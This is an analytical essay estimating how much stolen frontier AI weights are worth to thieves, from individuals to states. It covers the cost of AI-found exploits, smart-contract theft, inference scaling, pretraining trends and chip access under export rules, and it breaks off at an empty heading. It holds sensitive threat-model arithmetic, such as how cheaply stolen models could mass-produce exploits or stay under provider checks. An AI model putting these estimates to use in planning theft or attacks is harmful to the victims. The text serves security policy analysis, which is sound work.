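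A team of copies has done expert work in cryptography, with the time and cost recorded. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. The person directing them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest keys from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and no production system used HAWK.

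A thief might pay much less than $100,000. Anthropic's other main result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, cost about the same and took a billion output tokens over roughly a week. That averages 1,650 tokens a second, equivalent to 55 copies each writing 30 tokens a second. If Mythos is about as large as Kimi K3, and one B300 server can run around 30 copies at that speed, two servers would be enough, at about $11,000 for the week. The speed is an assumption, but Anthropic's cost is about nine times this estimate, which leaves room for error. Both of Anthropic's figures are for successful attempts, though, so the average cost including failures is probably higher.

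### When harm grows with the number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts give

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

expected number of successes = n × p

An attacker who wants to get into one particular network needs only one success, whereas a criminal who will rob anyone cares about how many successes to expect.

When p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is high, a few copies are enough. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions a simulated network on which Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed every time. At that rate, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, and ten would give 97%. Thousands more copies could add at most 3 percentage points.

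In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 agents, in simulation, against 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. None of the contracts had a known flaw. The agents found exploitable flaws in two, so p was very low, about 0.07%. By the formula, 1,000 attempts would have had an even chance of finding at least one flaw, and about 4,300 would have had a 95% chance. At $1.22 per attempt, 4,300 attempts would cost about $5,200.

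If a success brings in v dollars on average and an attempt costs c, the profit is

profit = n × (p × v − c)

The two flaws were worth a total of $3,694 and the search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or less than 8 cents per contract. Halving the cost of inference would have raised the profit ninefold, to $1,956. For crimes near the break-even point, a modest fall in inference cost can therefore determine whether a large campaign is profitable.

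Fraud has the same form if each person approached counts as an attempt and p is the share who pay. In both fraud and smart contract theft, n cannot exceed the number of targets worth trying. Of the more than 9.4 million contracts that appeared on the blockchain over six months, only 2,849 passed Xiao and colleagues' filters, one of which required at least $1,000 available to trade against. Their agents had an hour per contract, so the 3,000 slow copies on the thief's 64 chips could cover the whole list in an hour. More copies would mostly repeat the search. The money is also unevenly spread, with two of the 19 past flaws that models exploited accounting for 92% of the value. Rivals look for the same targets too. Four days after the agents found one of the new flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

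### What a software flaw costs to find

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) therefore divided the cost of the whole campaign by 24 to 48 findings in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*. They also estimated the cost of having experts check the 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla about its Firefox browser, of which 22 turned out to be security flaws. The lowest published figure comes from the security company Quantro Security, as reported by the news site Forkast.

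| Result | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reported finding in OpenBSD | at most $417–833 | Pesoli and colleagues |
| New flaw in a smart contract, with a working exploit | $1,738 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Crude browser exploit, with some protections removed | about $2,000 | Pesoli and colleagues |
| Verified demonstration of an exploit, in a controlled setting | $2.83 (median) | Forkast |
| Expert checking per accepted Firefox flaw (illustrative) | $255–2,545 | Pesoli and colleagues |

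The costs differ so much mainly because they are for different products. A suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless. An exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of a flaw, may succeed in a test but fail against a defended system. Exploit brokers reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a reliable, exclusive way into an iPhone, and none of the results in the table comes close to such an exploit.

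For developing exploits, a better model can help far more than extra copies. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced the two crude browser exploits in several hundred attempts, for about $4,000. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. If the number of attempts was similar, Opus 4.6 would have needed about $360,000 of attempts to match that. Mythos costs five times as much per token, at $25 per million read and $125 per million written, according to Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing*. At the same number of tokens per attempt, it would still cost only around $110 per exploit, compared with $2,000 for Opus 4.6.

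Epoch AI agrees that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development. On a scale combining roughly fifteen tests, it was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI is more doubtful about the model's advance in finding flaws. At 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model. But the count depends on n × p, the number of attempts times the success rate of each, and Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. More attempts could explain much of the rise, even if the success rate barely changed. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

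Cheaper public models can do some of this work. Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* describes a system that cost about $1,400 to develop, runs on cheap open models and has helped find 28 confirmed flaws in 18 projects. According to Compare the Cloud, eight cheaper models found a flaw Mythos had found, and one of them costs 11 cents per million tokens. Pesoli and colleagues point out that recognizing a known flaw is much easier than searching a large program for an unknown one, which weakens that comparison. Still, a thief who only wants to find flaws may gain little from stolen weights, while one who wants working exploits may gain a lot.

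Mark Beare, a security executive also quoted in Compare the Cloud, argues that cost naturally limits AI-assisted attackers. His argument applies better to paying customers than to thieves, who avoid the developer's prices and can run as many attempts as their own chips allow.

### Work that needs a large fleet

Automating AI research, or replacing much of a company's or a state's workforce, depends on the total amount of useful work:

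useful work = (the smaller of n and L) × w × t

Here n is the number of copies, L is the number that can usefully work at once, w is the work each does in a day and t is the number of days. A small number of copies also does some useful work, but this harm arises only when the total work is very large.

The thief's 64 chips could match roughly 1,000 to 10,000 workers on suitable jobs, so matching the whole staff of a company with 100,000 employees would take about 640 to 6,400 chips, at a rent of $2 million to $20 million a month. That is only $20 to $200 per worker, but few thieves other than states and large companies could get so many chips. The copies would also have to do the work well enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. For now, a stolen model would more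 likely take over parts of jobs than whole ones.

Frontier AI research needs even more computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. The thief's 64 chips cost $2.4 million a year, about 1/17,000 as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since Anthropic's spending also pays for serving customers. But automated researchers need chips for their experiments as well as to run, so a thief could not use every chip to run copies.

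Single projects can be much cheaper. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. A thief could afford many such projects without coming near the scale of a leading laboratory.

### Why copies do not add up like workers

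Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams may make the same discovery, in which case the second team adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models leave this out. In those models, each extra researcher can add less than the one before, but enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results. The level of that technology is the ceiling L in the formula for useful work.

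Carlini's compiler project reached a point where running 16 copies of the model was hardly better than running one. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. The extra copies became useful again after Carlini built a new test system that gave them different parts of the problem.

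Copies of one model are especially likely to duplicate work, because they tend to make the same choices in the same situation. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started a project together picked the same name for their branch of the code. Similarly, copies that all choose the same research idea waste most of their effort.

This also weakens the formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that they are independent. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Fifty million tokens is also enough for 25 of the shorter attempts. If each had its own 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long attempt.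 But if the 5% means that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, repeating an attempt doesn't help. Real tasks probably lie in between. For about 8% of the tasks in AISI's tests, the models succeeded only when the budget for an attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Coordination can reduce duplication. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 software projects while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part alone. The coordinating agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and the independent ones found 21 with 6.5 million, so the coordinating agents found about three times as many per token. However, roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside the areas assigned to the independent agents, and inside those areas the two methods did about equally well. In this search, the coordinating agents kept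 finding new flaws roughly in proportion to the work they did.

Teams do worse when each agent's work depends on the others'. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game, and all the games were bad. With two older models, the share of changes that made it into the final program fell steeply as the group grew. Two newer models avoided most conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only the newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 5, both shared files and merged most of its changes.

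Steps that must follow one another set another limit. If S days of work have to happen in order and W copy-days can run in parallel, then

time = S + W ÷ n

With S = 10 and W = 990, a hundred copies finish in about 20 days and 3,000 copies in 10.3, so thirty times as many copies only roughly halve the time. Faster copies help more. The thief's 64 chips could instead run 86 copies at 100 tokens a second, 3.3 times as fast. If the copies spend all their time generating text, the steps that must be done in order then take 3 days and the rest about 3.5. The 86 fast copies would finish in 6.5 days, sooner than the 3,000 slow ones. Experiments that faster copies can't speed up, such as training a model, would shrink this advantage.

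A large fleet can still be useful. Trammell expects automated research to speed up progress greatly, and thinks copies may be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share their records. Researchers have barely studied how quickly the ceiling will rise. The ceiling also applies to the developer, so if the developer has more copies than it can use well, a thief with a tenth as many might make much more than a tenth of the developer's progress.

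### Laboratories, money and victims

Some steps toward harm take no computing, so cheaper inference does not speed them up. For example, a planner with perfect advice still has to do the laboratory work, and someone who steals money still has to move it without getting caught.

People also have to check the results. Mythos Preview found its AES attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it. Attackers can likewise run an exploit to see whether it works, so checking probably slows them less than it slows researchers. Even so, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users had to direct the models and check their output.

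More flaws do not lead to proportionally more break-ins. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon figures in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches, stolen credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. An attacker who can buy a password cheaply has little reason to search for a new flaw. By the end of 2025, only about 1% of the flaws published that year had been confirmed as used in real attacks.

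*SoK* (2026), a review by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and elsewhere, examined ten years of public records and found no noticeable change so far in the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack. Yet AI agents were already finding, confirming and fixing flaws in real software without human help before the restricted frontier models of 2026 appeared, and open-weight models have since become about as autonomous as those agents at finding and confirming flaws. Public records miss undetected attacks and may lag behind the newest models. But if attackers had mainly lacked cheap copies, some change should probably have appeared by now.

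## Does heavy computing at the time of use make stolen weights less valuable?

A developer can make a model more capable by training it further or by letting it do more work on each task, such as reasoning at length or making many attempts. The second approach is called inference scaling, and whoever runs the model pays for it on every task. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argued that if progress came mainly from inference scaling, securing weights would matter less, because a thief would get weights that had become cheap to produce but would still have to pay for the expensive inference.

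### Ord's argument

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote at a time when AI companies were reportedly getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ord didn't claim to know that it had stalled. He worked out what would follow if it had:

1. Pretraining stays at about the level of GPT-4, and new abilities come from using more computing power per task.
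2. A thief therefore saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold a year as chips and methods improve.
3. The thief still has to pay for the heavy inference. At anything like the scale of a leading developer's service, this costs much more than the training did.
4. So the weights are worth less to a thief, and securing them matters less.

In Ord's example, inference per task grows 100-fold. The chips that trained a model can then handle only 1% as many tasks on the day it is ready, because they can run fewer copies or have to run each one more slowly. His rule of thumb converts the extra inference into an equivalent amount of pretraining:

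effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, 10 times the inference is worth about 5 times the pretraining (10^0.7), and 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times. The studies behind the rule support exponents from 0.5 to 1, so 100 times the inference could be worth as little as 10 times the pretraining or as much as 100 times.

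How the developer gets this gain matters a lot to a thief. Developers who want the most from their training budget usually increase the size of the model and the amount of training text by the same factor. Pretraining with 25 times the computing power then produces a model five times as large, and each token takes about five times as much computing to generate. The thief with 64 rented chips, who could run 3,000 slow copies of the current model, would complete as many tasks with the larger model as 600 of those copies do now. If the gain came from writing 100 times as many tokens per task instead, the thief would complete only as many as 30 of those copies do now.

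### How much a thief has to run before training looks cheap

Ord gives a rough formula for the total computing power a model uses over its lifetime. Leaving out the training that follows pretraining, it is

C ≈ N × D + d × N × I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training text, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens per answer. A thief pays only for the second term. It exceeds the first when d × I, the total number of tokens written, is greater than D, which Ord puts at about 10 trillion for a GPT-4-level model.

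At the estimated 19 trillion tokens a day, OpenAI would pass that point in about 13 hours. The thief's 64 chips write about 90,000 tokens a second and would need three and a half years. Inference scaling doesn't change these times, since it uses the same tokens on fewer answers. The comparison is crude because it ignores the input that agents read and that training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token. But it suggests that the claim about running costs applies to a thief who operates like a large AI company, and much less to one with a few servers.

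The falling cost of training supports Ord's argument more strongly. If matching GPT-4 initially costs the reported $78 million and that cost falls fourfold a year, it will be about $1.2 million after three years, the same as six months' rent for the 64 chips.

A slower fall in cost would lead to much the same conclusion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the computing power needed fell about 1.9-fold a year, and the cost fell about 2.8-fold a year once the falling price of chip performance is included. At that rate, matching GPT-4 would cost about $3.5 million after three years. These runs were far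 smaller than a frontier run, so the rate may not apply at that scale. Still, if pretraining had stopped at GPT-4's level, many groups could by now have trained or downloaded an equivalent model, and few would need to steal one.

### Did pretraining stall?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), using a measure called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A lower number means better prediction.

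overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probability, GPT-4 typically gave the right next token about a 40% chance and the later model about 47%. That may look like a small gain, but it applies to every token the model writes.

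*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organization METR, fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.15, the difference between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

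Ord's premise was a fair description of OpenAI when he wrote, but it stopped being true about a year later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise concludes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved over the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved enormously by GPT-6.2.

The measurements have some weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text from its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change could have hidden some progress in the earlier period. Pretraining would then have stalled less completely than the graph suggests, which would weaken Ord's premise further. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing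 the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss curve also falls over time, which is further evidence against a general stall.

The fast pace may not continue. A forum user argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast pace is partly a one-time catch-up, and pretraining progress could slow again. But a model stolen now would already include the gains from that catch-up.

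The money a thief saves has grown too. By mid-2026, the most expensive training runs cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, or somewhere near $800 million, which is enough to rent the 64 chips for more than 300 years. A rival who knew the developer's latest methods might get the same result for less, and OpenAI's graph doesn't show how much of the recent gain came from better methods and how much from more computing power.

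### How long the extra running cost lasts

In February 2026, Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain responded to a later article by Ord that described inference costs as a lasting burden. Denain agreed that users pay these costs on every task, but argued that the cost of any given ability falls too quickly for the burden to last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because its tokens were more expensive, the cost fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or a rate of fivefold per year.

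This is a good reply about the future of AI progress, but the reduction in tokens came from switching to a new model. Someone who had stolen o4-mini would still need 43 million tokens in December, unless they trained it to reason more briefly.

Denain estimated very roughly that inference costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold increase in inference cost would disappear in two to three years. The cost of running the same weights probably falls only about 2.5-fold a year, so a thief would have to wait about five years. In Denain's example, a job that costs $50,000 at first might cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. With the same weights, it would cost $20,000 after one year and $8,000 after two.

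Ord's point about lasting costs is therefore stronger for thieves than for AI users in general. A stolen model's lead may last only about a year, and the thief has to pay most of the initial cost during that time. Denain warned that the fast trend may partly reflect benchmarks on which small, imitative models do unusually well. If so, newer models will take longer to replace the stolen one on real work, and the weights will keep their value for longer.

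### Longer tasks and more expensive work

Spending per task has risen sharply since reasoning models appeared, which might suggest that inference scaling is driving most of the progress. In Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, Ryan Greenblatt separated two reasons for the rise. Models now do longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, and models may cost more relative to a person doing the same task.

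Suppose a model does an hour's work for $2 when a person would charge $60. If its successor does an eight-hour job for $16, the cost per task has risen eightfold but is still a thirtieth of the human price. If the successor instead spends $16 on the one-hour job to get it right more often, the cost relative to the human price has also risen eightfold. Only in the second case has the developer used extra inference to increase ability in the sense that matters for Ord's argument.

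A 2026 analysis of METR's test data found no increase in the cost of using models relative to human labor as the models improved. It compared costs on tasks that each model completed near its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The leading models did these tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than one thirty-second of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months, much as it did with no spending limit.

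Ord had found moderate evidence of the opposite from another METR chart. He took the budget per task beyond which extra spending helped little and divided it by the time horizon. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, even though it typically spent only $1.29 when it succeeded on a task of that length. The budget is larger because the horizon also depends on occasional successes at much longer tasks, which the budget has to cover.

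The lower figure seems to be the better estimate of what a large amount of ordinary work costs. The higher one is closer to what a thief should be ready to spend on a single job that the model can barely do. Even the lower figure may be somewhat too low for ordinary work, because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length, and test tasks have clearer goals than most real work.

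At 3% of the human cost, inference could become 30 times as expensive and still cost a thief less than hiring people. Even if people were cheaper, a criminal might prefer the model, since it is hard to hire experts for secret or illegal work.

### What reinforcement learning puts into the weights

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This teaches models to reason at length, use tools and notice their own mistakes. Because the training changes the weights, a thief who copies them also gets these skills. According to Raschka, the later stages of training let a model use the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

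Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A thief with GPT-4o's weights could not have closed that gap just by letting the model write more. Similarly, Denain writes that earlier models could not do many of METR's harder tasks with any amount of inference. Ord himself notes that many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a point, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much inference might waste most of it.

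Ord's argument assumes that teaching a model to reason at length is a small one-time cost. But in the later article, he estimated that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. On a chart of o1's mathematics scores, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI considers this estimate shaky because it comes from a few points on a chart without numbers on one axis, and because training methods have probably improved since. If Ord is right, though, developers who keep scaling up reinforcement learning must spend heavily to put new abilities into the weights, and a thief avoids all of that spending.

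The evidence doesn't clearly show how much of the recent progress in AI came from training and how much from inference. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up around the time developers began using more inference, more reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning. One of four measures showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. This could mean that the faster progress depends on a lot of computing at the time of use, or that developers had not trained their models for such tasks.

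A more recent hypothesis is also that some models use extra output tokens better than others. METR researchers proposed it in December 2026 as a possible reason why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while general measures of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even if pretraining stalled again, the weights could keep getting more valuable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

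Ord also considered developers using heavy inference during training, which makes stolen weights more valuable. His example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program. It used a neural network to search through thousands of possible moves, then trained the network to predict the results of that search without running it, and repeated this until the network stopped improving. The final program was rated 5,185 with search, far above any human player, and the network alone still reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Someone who stole that network would have had a professional-level player that needed no search, and could have added search for the most important moves.

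Developers of language models can get a similar effect through distillation. They pay for the inference once, and anyone who copies the weights gets the benefit.

### Where heavy inference still limits a thief

Ord's argument works best for harms that require running many copies of a model at once. Matching the staff of a company with 100,000 employees would take an estimated 640 to 6,400 chips. If each task needed 100 times as many tokens, that would rise to 64,000 to 640,000 chips, and the monthly rent per worker would rise from $20–$200 to $2,000–$20,000. At the upper end, a thief could often hire people for less. This is an extreme case, since the original estimate already includes the long reasoning that GPT-5 used on software tasks, and there is no steady rise in cost relative to people in the METR data. The extra tokens also wouldn't put the thief further behind the developer in relative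 terms, because the developer's copies would need them too.

Where harm grows with the number of attempts, extra inference is worth paying for only if it raises the success rate enough. The agents that searched 2,849 smart contracts found flaws worth $3,694 at a cost of $3,476. With ten times the inference per contract, they would have needed to find flaws worth more than nine times as much to break even. A thief can limit the cost by using short attempts to choose targets and saving long ones for the most promising. Ord points out that inference can be varied in this way, with perhaps 1,000 times the normal amount for one hard problem and no extra for easy ones. Using a larger model doesn't give the thief this flexibility, because it raises the cost of every token.

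Heavy inference is a much weaker obstacle to an attacker who needs only one success. Suppose someone planning an attack lets a stolen model use 2 million tokens to reason about a question that normally takes 20,000. At 30 tokens a second, the answer takes about 18.5 hours. A server that can hold a model the size of Kimi K3 rents for $34 an hour, so the answer costs about $630 even if the server does nothing else, and twenty such answers cost about $12,600. The extra reasoning may also not help much. Ord expects it to help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, while advice on a biological attack depends more on the model's knowledge, which is in the weights.

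## How much computing power could different thieves bring?

A thief's computing power could range from a few hours on one rented server to millions of chips. The estimates here start from an assumed budget for smaller actors and from the chips they own or use for larger ones. Each estimate is then converted into the number of copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro the actor could run, with each copy writing about 30 tokens a second.

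The number of model copies that can run per H100-equivalent (H100e) depends heavily on the type of chip. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e and ran 48 copies in SemiAnalysis' test, or about 19 per H100e. An H200 counts as one H100e and runs only 1.4 copies.

### Renting chips: one person, a criminal group and a company

Rental prices in late 2026 vary a lot by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. For the B300, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour in late November, about two and a half times the $4.25 in the earlier examples. Rising rents explain some of this gap. Spot prices for the similar B200 were 28% higher in November than in May, according to TMTPost's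 *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The rest presumably comes from differences in how the sources collect prices, so the estimates below use both B300 figures.

Even if an H100 could run as many copies as an H200, each copy would cost about $1.96 an hour, compared with 9 to 23 cents on a B300.

One person might spend $3,000 a month. A server of eight B300s costs at least $25,000 for a full month, so this person would have to rent one by the hour, for 35 to 88 hours a month. The server could run 384 copies of the model during those hours, though one person would struggle to find useful work for so many agents.

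A criminal group with $200,000 a month could rent the 64 B300s from the earlier example at the lower price, or 24 at the higher price. That is enough to run 1,200 to 3,000 copies of the model.

A company with $5 million a month could rent 630 to 1,600 B300s and run 30,000 to 77,000 copies. It could also get steadier prices by signing a long contract, since prices for two-year B200 contracts rose only 14% between May and November. But a company has more to lose from discovery than a criminal group does, and its accountants might ask what the chips were for, so it might rent fewer chips than it could afford.

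These prices could soon fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers after years of seemingly unlimited demand.

### What cloud providers must check

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

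The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of arithmetic speed. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Data centers that provided this much computing power before the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days to get a license.

A large provider therefore has to know who owns its biggest customers. But the test depends on the customer's nationality and amount of computing power, not on which model it runs. The criminal group's 64 chips equal 160 H100e, about a fifth of the threshold. The company's 1,600 to 4,000 H100e would exceed the threshold, but that matters only if the company is from a listed country.

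The US government has considered broader checks. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made cloud providers verify their customers' identities, but the Commerce Department had not put it into force when ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* appeared. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but would not require them to, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). For a small thief outside the listed countries, price is probably a tighter limit than these rules.

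The November rule also removed an export category for model weights that the government created in January 2025. US export controls now focus more on the chips that run a model than on the model itself.

### A mid-sized state

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, indicates what a state would have to spend. With only its first building running, the site had 19,000 H100e, used 42 megawatts and had cost $1.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Spread over five years, that is about $27 million a month before electricity. The estimate for a mid-sized state assumes that the state can afford one such building.

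Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which nobody seems to have tested with DeepSeek V4 Pro in a comparable way. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, counts as about 0.77 H100e and can read about 3.2 terabytes a second, or 4.2 terabytes a second per H100e. That is close to the H200's 4.8. If Ascend chips also run about 1.4 copies per H100e, as the H200 does, the building could run 27,000 copies. Huawei's less mature software would probably lower that number.

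For the same $27 million a month, the state could rent about 8,600 B300s at $4.25 an hour and run 410,000 copies, fifteen times as many. Access to Nvidia's newest chips can therefore matter more than budget. The November rule restricts that access for some mid-sized states. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying US company.

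### China

By August 2026, Horinger had grown to 81,000 H100e at a total cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has at least one site larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a data center with 123,000 H100e that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be using.

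ChinaTalk estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese developers need to train and serve their models, came to almost the same number. The first estimate has four parts:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
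| Imported legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

If the chips rented abroad are all as good as B300s, they could run about 20 million copies, compared with 2.5 million for all the other chips. The rented chips are the part of the supply that the November rule could reduce. They are also the part a state would be least willing to use for a secret theft, because foreign companies run many of these data centers and the stolen weights would have to sit on their servers.

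Counting in H100e understates the inference capacity of some chips inside China. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic but fast memory, which suits inference. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100e. At 1.4 copies per H100e, those chips would run about 310,000 copies, but if each H20 could run one copy, the total would be nearly 1.5 million.

Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, while it expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need for decode. Huawei's chips will probably stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. At an assumed price of $20,000, though, Huawei's Ascend 950DT offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, so it is better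 for running a stolen model than its arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026.

American exports could add more computing power than Huawei does. In January 2026, BIS began to consider exports of chips like the H200 to China case by case. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a shipment of three million H200s would exceed what China could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. It would roughly double China's total in H100e and could run another 4 million copies.

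### A rival frontier developer

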